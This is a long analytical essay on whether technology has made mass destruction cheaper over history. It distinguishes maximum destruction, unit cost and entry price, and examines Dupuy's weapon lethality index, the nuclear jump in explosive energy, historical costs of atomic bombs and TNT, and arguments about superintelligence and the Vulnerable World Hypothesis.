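# Has mass destruction become cheaper? Historical trends in the destructive power of technology and its cost

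## What the claim says, and three things it can mean

The cost of destruction is what a person, group or state must spend, in money, labor and skill, to kill people or wreck property. A common view is that technology has lowered this cost throughout history and will keep lowering it. The popular form of this view is a progression of weapons: someone with a stick can injure one person, someone with a gun can kill dozens, and a nuclear weapon can destroy a city. Writers on artificial intelligence often add that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including research and engineering, might invent weapons that are more destructive than nuclear bombs and much easier to get.

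Versions of the ladder also circulate well outside AI. The investor Warren Buffett, in remarks reproduced on the blog Farnam Street, said that a fanatic thousands of years ago could do little more than throw a stone, but that the ability to harm huge numbers of people has grown "exponentially" since 1945. Nathan Myhrvold (2013), in *Strategic Terrorism*, starts from the bronze tools that gave the ancient world both swords and scythes, and concludes that it is now technically feasible for a handful of people, perhaps even one, to kill millions or billions. No small group has come near such a toll. *Consequences of increased ability to kill*, a forum post, estimates that one person can now kill a few dozen to a few hundred people and predicts that this number will rise into the millions. Buffett's claim is about humanity's weapons as a whole, Myhrvold's is about small groups, and the forum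 post's is about any individual, so evidence for one may not support the others.

People who study humanity's long-term future care about the claim because a catastrophe that ended civilization would also cost every generation that might have followed. For them the number of actors able to cause it matters as much as its size. Suppose that nine governments can each end civilization, and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in a given year. If the chances are independent, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.9 percent. Now give the same ability to a million people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of using it. The yearly risk is about 63 percent, although each person is a thousand times less likely to act than each government was. (The figures are invented.)

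In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that the same person seldom has both the motive and the ability to cause mass destruction, because anyone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals, without large facilities or rare raw materials. Amodei argues that an AI system able to guide an untrained person through such an attack would remove the protection that the need for expertise has provided. He concedes that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a process that takes months, but thinks this is a flimsy safeguard.

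In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general worry the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. The hypothesis, as the physicist Michael Nielsen quotes it in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

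### Maximum destruction, unit cost and entry price

"Destruction has become cheaper" can refer to three quantities. *Maximum destruction* is the most that one weapon, or one use of it, can destroy. *Unit cost* is the money spent per unit of harm, such as dollars per death, per square kilometer destroyed or per ton of TNT equivalent (the mass of TNT that would release the same energy as the explosion). *Entry threshold* is the least money, people and skill an actor needs to cause mass destruction at all. Mass destruction means killing thousands of people or more, or causing comparable physical ruin, in one attack or one connected campaign.

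The three can move in different directions. The table below is a made-up example that lists weapons in the order they were discovered and counts 2,000 deaths as mass destruction.

| Weapon | Development and factories | Each further weapon | Deaths per weapon | Cost of one more death | Entry price using this weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bomb | none | $10,000 | 2 | $5,000 | $10 million |
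| Giant bomb | $5 billion | $10 million | 50,000 | $200 | $5.01 billion |
| Poison canister | $1 million | $100,000 | 100 | $1,000 | $3 million |

The giant bomb kills 25,000 times as many people as the small one, at a twenty-fifth of the cost per death. Yet it is useless to a militant group with $10 million, which could have bought a thousand small bombs. The poison canister is less destructive than the giant bomb and costs five times as much per death, but it is the only one of these weapons that brings mass destruction within reach of a group with $3 million.

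For the world as a whole, the entry price is the lowest figure in the last column. It stays at $10 million when the giant bomb arrives, because the small bomb is still available, and drops to $3 million with the canister. Invention by itself can therefore never raise the overall entry price. The price can rise only if better defense, stricter policing or scarcer materials make the old methods harder. It would therefore be unsurprising to find that new weapons have not raised the entry price, but evidence is needed to show that it has fallen and by how much.

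A cost in dollars also leaves out the number of people needed. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues on his blog The Technium that a more powerful technology takes more people to operate, and that involving more people brings more resistance to using it to kill. If he is right, maximum destruction could keep rising while mass destruction stayed out of reach of small groups. Nuclear weapons fit his rule well. Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear secrecy, describes even "cheap" nuclear programs as so costly that the bomb is a weapon made for and by states, though it notes that somebody might steal the material. The rule looks weaker for anything that spreads or copies itself, such as a germ, because it does not need people to operate it.

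### Which costs, and per unit of what

Marginal cost is the cost of one more weapon once the factories exist. Average cost is the cost per weapon with development and factories included. For the invented giant bomb, the marginal cost per death is $200 at any scale, but a government that builds only one has spent about $100,000 per death. With 100 bombs, the average falls to $1,200. The giant bomb's average cost per death drops below the small bomb's only once the government has built 21 giant bombs. Comparing the marginal cost of a modern weapon with the average cost of an old one can therefore show a steep historical decline that comes only from the difference in accounting.

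The unit cost of a nuclear weapon can be far below the entry price. Nielsen cites a Brookings study that put the cost of a B83, an American thermonuclear bomb with the force of up to 1.2 million tons of TNT, at $4.9 million in 1996 dollars. That includes research, development and testing, but not upkeep after deployment. He calculates that this is about $8,000 per kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT equivalent) in 2023 dollars. The same energy as electricity would cost on the order of $50,000 at wholesale prices. But the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Only a state that already had a nuclear industry could build bombs for $8,000 per kiloton.

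Prices from different years first need adjusting for inflation. The B83 costs about $4,100 per kiloton in 1996 dollars, and comparing that directly with a figure in 2023 dollars would make destruction appear to have doubled in price when only the value of money had changed. Adjusting for inflation does not account for growing wealth, however. If a method of killing costs the same in real terms for a century while incomes rise fivefold, many more people can afford it. The price in years of ordinary income may therefore be a more useful measure for a question about small actors.

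The choice of unit matters just as much. The area that a blast flattens grows more slowly than its energy. Eight times the energy roughly doubles the radius of a given degree of damage, which quadruples the area. A bomb with eight times the energy at six times the price is therefore 25 percent cheaper per ton of TNT equivalent but about 50 percent more expensive per square kilometer. The number of deaths also depends on how many people live in that area and what shelter they have. A pathogen releases no explosive energy, so a table in dollars per ton of TNT would rank it last even if it caused the worst imaginable epidemic. Malicious software can ruin a great deal of property without killing anyone, and Amodei worries about it less than about biology partly because it is less likely to cause deaths.

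### A price list is not a trend

A price list gives the cost of various weapons at one date, while a trend is a change over time in the cost of doing the same harm. The stick, the gun and the nuclear bomb all exist today, so comparing their power and price gives a present-day price list, even though arranging them in order of invention makes it look like a trend.

Even as a list, the popular version is imprecise at the low end, because attackers with knives have also killed the "dozens" it assigns to the gun. Gwern's *terrorism is not effective* lists massacres by people without guns. In two of them, one man stabbed 19 people to death in Sagamihara, Japan, in 2016, most of them in their sleep, and eight attackers with knives killed more than 33 in Kunming, China, in 2014.

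To establish a trend, a researcher would have to choose a fixed amount of harm, find the cheapest way of causing it at each of several dates, count the same kinds of expense each time and adjust for inflation. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and others have drawn up price lists for mass killing, but nobody seems to have compiled a cost series covering even a few centuries.

### Nielsen's graph

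In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) states the worry carefully. He draws a rough graph with two curves, one for beneficial and one for destructive capability, which both rise as humanity understands the world better. He explains in footnotes that the curves refer to technology easily available to ordinary individuals and small groups. He excludes the leaders of major powers, who have long been able to end civilization, so a hydrogen bomb in a state's arsenal does not raise the destructive curve, however large the bomb.

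The graph is therefore closely related to the entry price. If D(x) is the most destruction that an actor with total outlay x can cause, the entry price is the smallest x at which D(x) reaches mass destruction. Nielsen instead holds x at the means of an ordinary person or small group and asks how D changes over time. He then draws a horizontal line at the level of catastrophic risk to humanity. If the destructive curve crosses it, somebody has found what he calls a "recipe for ruin": a simple, inexpensive procedure that people of typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Cheap antimatter bombs or easily made deadly pandemics would qualify. Whether a given technology qualifies also depends on its surroundings, since a virus that devastates one population may do little harm to another that is immune to it.

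Superintelligence could change the rate of this trend, because it could speed up discovery of every kind. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) accepts a skeptic's objection that the real concern is then scientific ingenuity in general, and AI only incidentally. He concludes that a perfectly obedient AI system could be as dangerous as a rogue one if it gave enough power to the wrong user.

The graph has no data behind it. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, calls such drawings "heuristic intuition pumps, not rigorous models". The same essay contains a short history that separates the quantities better than the ladder does. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, but it took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he writes, bioengineering has made world-changing destruction "plausibly available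 to smaller actors at much lower cost". Between 1900 and 1960, maximum destruction rose but remained enormously expensive. The entry price falls only in the last step, which rests on a judgment of what is plausible because no small actor has caused destruction on that scale.

Nielsen also considers a rival view, that norms and institutions may have grown fast enough to hold an individual's *effective* ability to do harm roughly level even as tools became more powerful. Over the past four centuries, when science added most to individual power, interpersonal violence declined and people became much safer. He takes this view seriously as a description of the past but doubts that the pattern will continue by itself.

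### The argument step by step

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. Maximum destruction has risen.
2. The unit cost of destruction has fallen.
3. The entry price of mass destruction has fallen.
4. Defense does not keep pace with attack.
5. These trends will continue under superintelligence.
6. Therefore small actors will be able to devastate civilization.

The conclusion can hold even if unit cost does not fall. A group with $3 million cares whether that is enough, and much less about the price per death. Nor is a fall in unit cost sufficient, since a low cost per kiloton, like the B83's, lets a rich state build a bigger arsenal but does not help a small group. Rising maximum destruction is not sufficient either, as the hydrogen bomb shows. The conclusion does require that some affordable method reach the scale of a civilization, whether through one very large weapon, many small ones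 or something that spreads unaided.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the entry price, on defense and on whether the trend continues. The entry price has to fall to a level that far more people can afford. A drop from $20 billion to $2 billion would be large but would still exclude nearly everybody. The third and sixth steps also differ in scale. Mass destruction begins at thousands of deaths, and a method that kills thousands cheaply might not be able to kill billions at any price.

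Nielsen argues that institutions build society-wide protection more slowly than technology creates threats. Amodei sees that imbalance in biology, where a pathogen spreads by itself but vaccination has to be organized, though he thinks defenders have a better chance against cyberattacks. Nielsen also presents the skeptic's reply that safety and capability develop together, as when governments responded to ozone damage with the Montreal Protocol. If safety keeps up as technology speeds up, the minimum cost of mass destruction could stop falling or even rise, and small actors would be no more able to cause it than they are now.

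Superintelligence is supposed mainly to speed up invention. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of progress compressed into a decade, and its list of what the last century produced includes the atomic bomb and biological weapons along with penicillin. Faster invention would bring forward whatever weapons were coming anyway, but they would not necessarily be cheap.

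The same conclusion does not require a historical trend, because a single discovery could reveal a cheap method that nobody suspected, much as nuclear fission revealed a source of energy that had seemed absurd. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who knew explosives well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. A flat cost curve would not refute this argument, since one exception is enough, but the argument also provides no rate or date. In 2023 Nielsen regarded the Vulnerable World Hypothesis as an open question; by 2026 he thought it very likely that superintelligence would find recipes for ruin. He attributes disagreement largely to the intuitions people acquire from their training, with physicists and chemists readier than economists to believe that such discoveries are possible.

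## How much a single weapon can destroy

The maximum destruction a single weapon can cause has clearly risen, since a modern bomb can destroy more than a sword. That comparison doesn't show whether the rise was steady or came in one great leap. A steady rise would give forecasters much more to extrapolate from than a single leap would. To tell the two apart, researchers need a scale on which they can compare a sword, a cannon and a nuclear bomb.

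In 1964, the US Army paid a group of military historians, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, to study how earlier armies had adapted to deadlier weapons. Their report that year, *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality*, lists 18 major advances, from the long Macedonian pike of about 359 BC to the atomic bomb. In an annex, the group's director, a retired colonel named Trevor Dupuy, devised a scale for scoring any weapon, the theoretical lethality index.

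### The theoretical lethality index

The index estimates how many people a weapon could put out of action in an hour under ideal conditions, with a target always within reach and ammunition that never runs out. For most weapons Dupuy multiplied six numbers:

- *Rate of fire*: blows or shots per hour.
- *Targets per strike*: the number of people one hit could disable if they stood packed together, with four square feet each.
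- *Relative effect*: the share of hits that put the victim out of action.
- *Range factor*: 1 plus the square root of the effective range in thousands of yards.
- *Accuracy*: the chance that an aimed shot hits.
- *Reliability*: an allowance for misfires, duds and faulty bowstrings.

A longbow in Dupuy's calculation shoots 100 arrows an hour at one person each, and 30 percent of hits incapacitate. Its range of 250 yards gives a range factor of 1.5, and he put its accuracy at 0.8 and its reliability at 0.95:

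100 × 1 × 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 34

The 105 mm howitzer, the American army's standard artillery piece in the Second World War, also fires 100 times an hour:

100 × 1,690 × 1 × 4.46 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 644,000

The howitzer scores about 19,000 times as high as the longbow, although it shoots no faster. Most of the difference comes from the number of targets per strike, which is 1,690 for the howitzer because a shell burst covers about 6,750 square feet and Dupuy assumed one soldier for every four square feet. The howitzer's longer range multiplies its score by only three, and the greater chance that a hit incapacitates multiplies it by slightly more than that.

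Dupuy counted mobility only for vehicles and aircraft. He added up the scores of the weapons on board, multiplied the sum by the square root of the speed in miles per hour, and added an allowance for the ability to survive hits. A First World War tank with two machine guns and a speed of 5 miles per hour scores 68,300. For nuclear weapons, he counted the people who would fit inside the area of effective blast and left out heat, radiation, and the aircraft or missile that carries the bomb.

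| Weapon | Theoretical lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword, pike and other hand weapons | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Arquebus (an early handheld gun) | 10 |
| 17th-century musket | 19 |
| 18th-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle | 154 |
| Springfield magazine rifle, 1903 | 778 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 |
| 16th-century 12-pounder cannon | 43 |
| 18th-century 12-pounder cannon | 3,970 |
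| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 |
| 105 mm howitzer | 644,000 |
| V-2 ballistic missile | 861,000 |
| Second World War medium tank | 2,203,000 |
| Second World War fighter-bomber | 3,037,900 |
| 20-kiloton nuclear bomb | 48,550,000 |
| One-megaton nuclear bomb | 661,500,000 |

Handheld weapons barely improved for most of this history. The arquebus was so slow, inaccurate and unreliable that it scores half as much as a sword, and no infantry gun in the list scores higher than the longbow until the 18th century. Scores for cannon rose earlier, mainly because Dupuy credited crews with 5 shots an hour in the 16th century and 240 in the 18th. The next large increase came with high-explosive shells, which disable people across an area instead of along a line.

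Many inputs are guesses, as Dupuy admitted. He chose the range formula partly by intuition, and he assumed that a 12-pound cannonball would mow down 12 men. The longbow's lead over the crossbow, which scores 32, is therefore meaningless, but a large error in any one factor would not erase a difference of several thousandfold.

The index also understates the jump to nuclear weapons, because it compares an hour of howitzer fire with a single nuclear explosion. A 20-kiloton bomb scores about 75 times as much as the howitzer. On the same assumptions, it would score nearly 29,000 times as much as a single howitzer shell.

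The list stops in 1964, and conventional weapons have improved since then. *A Short History of War* (Gabriel and Metz, 1992) describes an American rocket launcher that can put 8,000 explosive rounds on an area the size of six football fields in under 45 seconds.

### The nuclear jump

Energy per kilogram is a simpler measure, and it does not depend on how closely people stand together. The research group AI Impacts used it to compare explosives. Gunpowder holds about two-thirds as much energy per kilogram as TNT. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. More than a thousand years of chemistry had therefore improved explosives at most threefold. In 1945, the best explosive was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for its weight, and by 1960 the figure was 5 million.

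AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the first jump, from chemical explosives to the Fat Man bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, was equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. This estimate assumes exponential growth, and a linear trend gives somewhat over 3,000 years. The data leave out many improvements between the years 800 and 1942, but this hardly matters here because all chemical explosives fall within a narrow range of power for their weight. The method slightly favors chemical explosives, because it counts the whole weight of Fat Man, including the casing, but only the explosive filling of ordinary bombs.

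The reason for the jump is physical. A chemical explosion rearranges the bonds between atoms, while a fission bomb splits their nuclei, and the energies involved differ enormously. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, sets out the gap with figures like these:

| Material | Kind of energy | Megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | Chemical | 3 |
| TNT | Chemical | 4.6 |
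| Gasoline | Chemical | 44.4 |
| Compressed hydrogen | Chemical | 142 |
| Tritium | Nuclear decay | 583,529 |
| Uranium | Nuclear fission | 80,620,000 |

Tritium, the poorest nuclear source listed, releases about 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen, the richest chemical one, and no listed source falls between them. Better chemistry could never have closed that gap. Gasoline releases more energy per kilogram than TNT because it burns with oxygen from the air, while TNT carries its own oxygen. TNT is useful in a bomb because it releases its energy almost at once.

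The first products based on a powerful new principle can still be weak. Grace gives the example of jet-propelled cars, which at first were only slightly faster than the best piston-engine cars. She argues that nuclear weapons could not start that way, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, to keep going. A commenter objected that very weak nuclear weapons are possible, such as the American Davy Crockett, with an explosive force of about 10 tons of TNT. Someone replied that such a weapon is still far more powerful than TNT by weight. The objection weakens Grace's explanation of why the first bombs were so large, but it doesn't change the gap in energy per kilogram.

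Scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear test. Grace calculates that even if bombs had improved evenly over those years, each year would have brought about a thousand years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

Dupuy plotted his index on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the score. On such a graph, swords, guns and bombs can seem to lie along one rising curve. Energy per kilogram, by contrast, stayed nearly flat for a millennium, jumped once, and then rose about a thousandfold in 15 years. AI Impacts found no clear sign of a similar jump in energy per dollar.

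That rate of increase could not have lasted long. Complete fission of uranium releases about 17.5 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, so by 1960 designs relying on fission could improve by less than a factor of four. Fusion raises that limit, but only by a few times. States also stopped building ever larger bombs. The largest ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released about 50 megatons. The B61-12, a recent American bomb, has a maximum yield of about 50 kilotons and replaces one with a yield of up to 360 kilotons. The maximum destructive power of bombs therefore rose mostly within about 20 years and has not risen since.

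### Why battles did not become thousands of times deadlier

According to the 1964 report, the atomic bomb is the only weapon whose invention changed the balance of power by itself. Earlier weapons changed it only after armies had found tactics to suit them. Adoption alone usually took 15 to 20 years, and the people under fire were adapting in the meantime.

Dupuy checked his scores against casualties, including prisoners and the missing. He scored weapons by the hour partly because he supposed that a fighter in a major battle spent about an hour a day in direct combat, so the scores should be roughly comparable with casualties per weapon per day. In the Napoleonic Wars, a 12-pounder cannon, with a score of 3,970, caused an average of 23.6 casualties per day of battle. In the Second World War, a 105 mm howitzer, with a score 160 times as high, caused an average of 20.1. A magazine rifle scored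 about 17 times as high as a flintlock musket but caused fewer casualties per day.

These figures are rough. Nobody recorded which weapons caused the wounds at Austerlitz, so Dupuy assumed that blades caused 30 percent of them and that cannon and muskets shared the rest equally. His numbers for the world wars come from short periods of very heavy fighting. But the cannon estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred for the index to work as a forecast of casualties.

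The main explanation is that soldiers spread out. Gabriel and Metz reproduce Dupuy's later estimates of the ground that an army of 100,000 occupied, which work out as follows:

| Period | Square meters per soldier |
|---|---|
| Antiquity | 10 |
| Napoleonic Wars | 200 |
| American Civil War | 257.5 |
| First World War | 2,475 |
| Second World War | 27,500 |
| Arab-Israeli War of 1973 | 40,000 |

The index assumes one target for about every 0.4 square meters, which is far denser than even ancient armies were. Dupuy estimated that nonnuclear weapons became 2,000 times as lethal between antiquity and modern times, while troop dispersion increased by a factor of 4,000. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017) reports that he attributed this dispersion to fear.

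In 1964 Dupuy tried to show that an army's firepower and the area it occupied grew together. He added up the scores of all the weapons in a typical force of 100,000 men. Between the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War, the total grew by a factor of 233 and the area by a factor of 215. The First World War fits badly, because firepower was 42 times the Napoleonic level but the area was only 17 times as large. Dupuy took this as evidence that commanders had not yet adapted to their weapons. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization considered the match between firepower and area extremely significant, but the comparison rests on four wars, and its area for the Second World War is about 60 percent larger than the one in Dupuy's own later table.

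Firepower also cannot explain all of the dispersion. Christopher Lawrence, who heads the Dupuy Institute, tentatively concluded that dispersion stayed about constant from 1600 to 1815, when it depended on things other than firepower, and followed the lethality of weapons only after 1815 (*TDI Friday Read*, 2018). If he is right, most of the twentyfold increase between antiquity and Napoleon must have happened before 1600, when handheld guns scored no better than bows.

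### Did loss rates fall?

Lawrence's *Lethality in War by Numbers* states that loss rates among forces in combat have declined over the past four hundred years even as weapons became more lethal. The Dupuy Institute's *Dispersion versus Lethality* argues that the reaction to firepower, which involved more than dispersion, has outweighed the growth in firepower. The 1964 report shows the earlier part of the decline. Defeated armies lost 40 percent of their men killed and wounded in a typical 16th-century battle, 30 percent in the Thirty Years' War and 16 percent in the wars of the French Revolution. The figure rose to 20 percent under Napoleon, who attacked in dense columns.

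The later figures are harder to compare. The report gives 14 percent for the American Civil War, 20.5 percent for the First World War and 18 percent for the Second, but the last two are single-day losses among heavily engaged American units. They show that such a unit could still lose as large a share of its men as a beaten Napoleonic army. A falling rate for a whole army may partly reflect the growing number of soldiers who drive trucks or repair equipment far from the front. The Dupuy Institute notes that losses in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War resembled those in intense battles of the Second World War, and that both were below those of the First.

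The evidence for antiquity is much weaker. A table in Gabriel and Metz shows battle mortality falling from about 90 percent in ancient times to about 20 percent in Korea, but the ancient figures come from the *Iliad* and the *Aeneid*. In the *Iliad*, 192 of the 213 warriors counted die, which is probably due more to the conventions of epic poetry than to the deadliness of Bronze Age wounds.

In *Fireside Friday, February 26, 2021* (acoup.blog, 2021), the historian Bret Devereaux cites an estimate that 8 to 9 percent of Roman soldiers engaged in battle between 200 and 168 BC were killed. The corresponding figure is about 4 to 5 percent for both sides at Gettysburg in 1863, nearly 8 percent at the First Battle of the Marne in 1914, and about 3 percent for the Allies in the Battle of the Bulge. Devereaux has little confidence in most of his conclusions, but he is more confident that casualty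 figures from ancient pitched battles do not seem wildly higher or lower than modern ones.

Devereaux also describes how guns did make battle deadlier in West Africa and North America, where losses in open battle rose so much that people stopped fighting that way. West African armies had earlier fought hand to hand, often with blunt weapons, because the victors wanted captives. Their societies could not bear the losses that guns caused. Dupuy's index would not have predicted this, since it rates a 17th-century musket slightly below a sword. Loss rates can also miss a weapon's effect, because when a weapon makes open battle intolerable, the battles that would have shown its effect never take place.

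Dispersion may not protect soldiers indefinitely. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, Ukrainian forces reported high numbers of drone kills from October to December 2025, after Russian troops had fully adopted dispersed tactics. The article acknowledges that the data are too coarse to prove that dispersion has stopped working.

The number of people a bomb can kill depends heavily on how densely they are gathered. Dupuy used a blast area of about 95 square miles for a one-megaton bomb. His packed crowd would put 661.5 million people in that area, more than lived in any country except China when he wrote. At the density he estimated in 1964 for an army corps of the Second World War, the same area would contain about 5,500 soldiers. A city cannot spread out as an army can, and at 10,000 residents per square mile it would have 950,000 people there. The index can rank weapons by what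 they could do to a crowd, but estimating deaths requires the actual number of people within reach.

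## What destruction costs with simple weapons, bombs and nuclear weapons

Weapons have become far more powerful, but there seems to be no long record of how much it cost to cause destruction with them. The Dupuy Institute's *Cost and Lethality* reprints a 2001 forum post answering a question about how the ratio of cost to lethality had changed over time. The writer, a member of the institute, had never seen an analysis comparing the two and noted that Trevor Dupuy's main books on combat did not address cost.

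The post lists nine difficulties, most of them about what to count. Personnel is the largest item in the American defense budget, but it is hard to say whether a captain who earns $55,000 a year is 10 percent more effective than one who earns $50,000. Armies also spend heavily on things other than weapons, such as trucks, radios, hospitals, bases and intelligence. Weapons also depend on one another. An army that bought only the weapon with the lowest cost per square meter of killing power might own nothing but 155 mm howitzers, which would severely limit what it could do.

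Some of these difficulties are smaller when the aim is only to kill, because the killers need not hold ground or defeat another army. But a cost estimate that leaves out labor and supporting equipment can still make both a machete and a nuclear warhead seem far cheaper to use than they are.

### Rwanda

In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, killers murdered at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. Soldiers and militiamen used guns and grenades, but many of the killers used machetes and clubs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology steadily lowered the cost of killing, because then the cheapest mass killings should be the ones that used the newest weapons.

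The hand tools could have cost very little. If the organizers had bought one new $5 machete for every victim, they would have spent $5 per death, or $2.5 million for 500,000 deaths. Both the price and the number of machetes are assumptions, but even at $20 each the total would be only $10 million. The organizers may have spent less, since many farming households already owned a machete.

Labor would have cost more than the tools. Assuming that 200,000 people took part for all hundred days and that a day of their work was worth $1, labor adds $20 million, or $40 per death. The total of $45 per death leaves out the state's role. Officials, soldiers and militia leaders directed the killing, radio broadcasts encouraged it, and men at roadblocks stopped people from escaping. A private group with the same $22.5 million could not have bought all of that. Rwanda therefore suggests that killing with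 very old tools can cost very little per death, but not that a small group could afford mass killing.

### Energy per dollar

For explosives, AI Impacts estimated what a given amount of energy cost before and after the first atomic bombs. Its figures, in 2014 dollars, are:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, marginal cost | $16,800 |
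| Atomic bomb, 1946, average cost | $111,000 |
| Planned American arsenal, 2013 | $400 |

On these figures, explosive energy from the first atomic bombs cost more than explosive energy from TNT. Nuclear weapons became about 26 times cheaper than TNT per unit of energy only much later. However, every row depends on at least one weak input.

The TNT price comes from a congressional hearing, where a speaker expected TNT to cost an average of 44 cents a pound. AI Impacts dates the price to 1920 and adjusts it to $5.20 a pound, or $10,400 a ton, but its footnote cites a hearing on a 1918 bill. Adjusting from 1918 would give nearly $14,000 a ton, because American consumer prices rose by about a third between those years. For ammonium nitrate, AI Impacts used 10 cents a pound, the bottom of a range of 10 to 15.5 cents. The top of the range would give about $8,700 per ton of TNT equivalent. None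 of these prices includes a bomb's casing, fuse or assembly.

The price of TNT in the First World War may also be a poor guide to its price in the Second. Toluene is a main ingredient of TNT, and coke ovens were its only large-scale commercial source in the First World War. During the Second, Time's *Oil* column reported that the techniques for producing toluene by then overlapped with those for aviation gasoline. If the new methods made TNT cheaper, the atomic bomb was more expensive relative to TNT than the table shows.

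AI Impacts bases its estimate of the atomic bomb's marginal cost on an anecdote. Just before the flight to Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million. AI Impacts converts this to $335 million in 2014 dollars and divides it by the bomb's yield, 20,000 tons of TNT. It is unclear from the exchange whether Sweeney meant the cost of making one more bomb.

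Other evidence from the time points to very different costs. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) reproduces figures from General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. He reported $1,595 million for plants, research and housing, and $405 million for operations up to August 1945. The project had built four devices by then, so operations alone cost about $100 million per device, including starting up the plants. The book also cites the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's estimate that the existing plants should easily bring the unit cost down to about $1 million. That would be about $670 per ton in 2014 dollars, less than a fifteenth of AI Impacts' price for TNT. The plausible range for the marginal cost therefore runs from well above the price of TNT to well below it.

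AI Impacts calculated the average cost of $111,000 per ton by dividing $20 billion among nine bombs of 20 kilotons each. The $20 billion comes from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, a page from the *Atomic Audit* study of American nuclear spending. Brookings gives the figure in 1996 dollars, but AI Impacts labeled it as 2014 dollars, so the average is too low. Adjusting the Brookings figure for consumer prices raises the average to nearly $170,000 per ton. AI Impacts also quotes a separate estimate of $26 billion in 2014 dollars, which would make the average about $144,000.

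These averages divide Brookings' total, which stops in August 1945, by nine bombs, five of which the United States finished later. Brookings itself divides the total by the four devices that existed by August 1945, which gives $5 billion each. At 20 kilotons apiece, that is about $375,000 per ton after conversion to 2014 dollars.

The average was so high because the project had to build an industry first. Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, accounted for more than 80 percent of spending through 1945. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, accounted for 4 percent. The whole project cost nearly two-thirds as much as all the bombs, mines and grenades that the United States bought from 1942 to 1945.

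The figure for the planned modern arsenal is just as uncertain. AI Impacts divided $60 billion by 3,000 weapons and assumed that each had a yield of 50 kilotons, the maximum for the B61-12 bomb. At least some of the 3,000 appear to be refurbished warheads, which may cost less than new ones. The assumed yield affects the figure even more. If a $20 million weapon had the 360-kiloton yield of the bomb that the B61-12 replaces, its energy would cost $56 per ton.

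Brookings' *What Nuclear Weapons Delivery Systems Really Cost* estimates that the ten 300-kiloton warheads on a Cold War MX missile cost about $49 million in total, in 1996 dollars. That is $16 per ton of explosive yield, or about $25 in 2014 dollars. The true costs are secret, so Brookings used a rough average for all American warheads and bombs, about $4.9 million each. Using the same price for every warhead makes the large ones look cheap per ton, whatever they really cost.

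Energy per dollar did improve, since $25 is about 400 times less than AI Impacts' price for TNT. But the improvement came with larger yields and mass production, and the first bombs may have brought no gain. By 1950, American planners were praising nuclear weapons as a "bigger bang for a buck". Nobody ever validated that assumption, according to *Atomic Audit*, as AI Impacts quotes it.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, asks why the cost of explosive energy did not jump when energy per kilogram did. She compares the $25 million bomb with about $21 million for the equivalent TNT. (She gives the bomb's yield as 200 kilotons, but her price for the TNT matches a yield of only 20.) One possible explanation is that people start a project as soon as it is worth its cost, so new technologies rarely begin as great bargains. She rejects this for nuclear weapons because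 only a few years earlier even physicists generally thought them impossible, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall.

Grace finds somewhat more support for another explanation, that buyers of explosives care more about cost than about weight. They look for every small saving in cost, so costs change gradually, while weight has more room for a sudden improvement. One case cannot establish such a rule, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring a sudden fall in price from a sudden rise in power.

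### Why energy misleads

Energy is a poor measure of destruction because the radius of blast damage grows only with the cube root of the energy, and the area with the energy to the power of 2/3. If an air force replaces one 20,000-ton explosion with 20,000 bombs of one ton each, the total area grows by a factor of:

20,000 ÷ 20,000^(2/3) = 20,000^(1/3) ≈ 27

This assumes that the small bombs fall far enough apart for their blasts not to overlap, and it ignores fire and radiation. By the same cube-root rule, about 740 one-ton bombs would flatten as much as one 20-kiloton bomb. The US War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947) put the equivalent at 800 to 900 tons of TNT in smaller, efficiently dispersed charges. The rule gives the same total for charges of 1.3 to 1.8 tons, but the War Department probably used the same rule.

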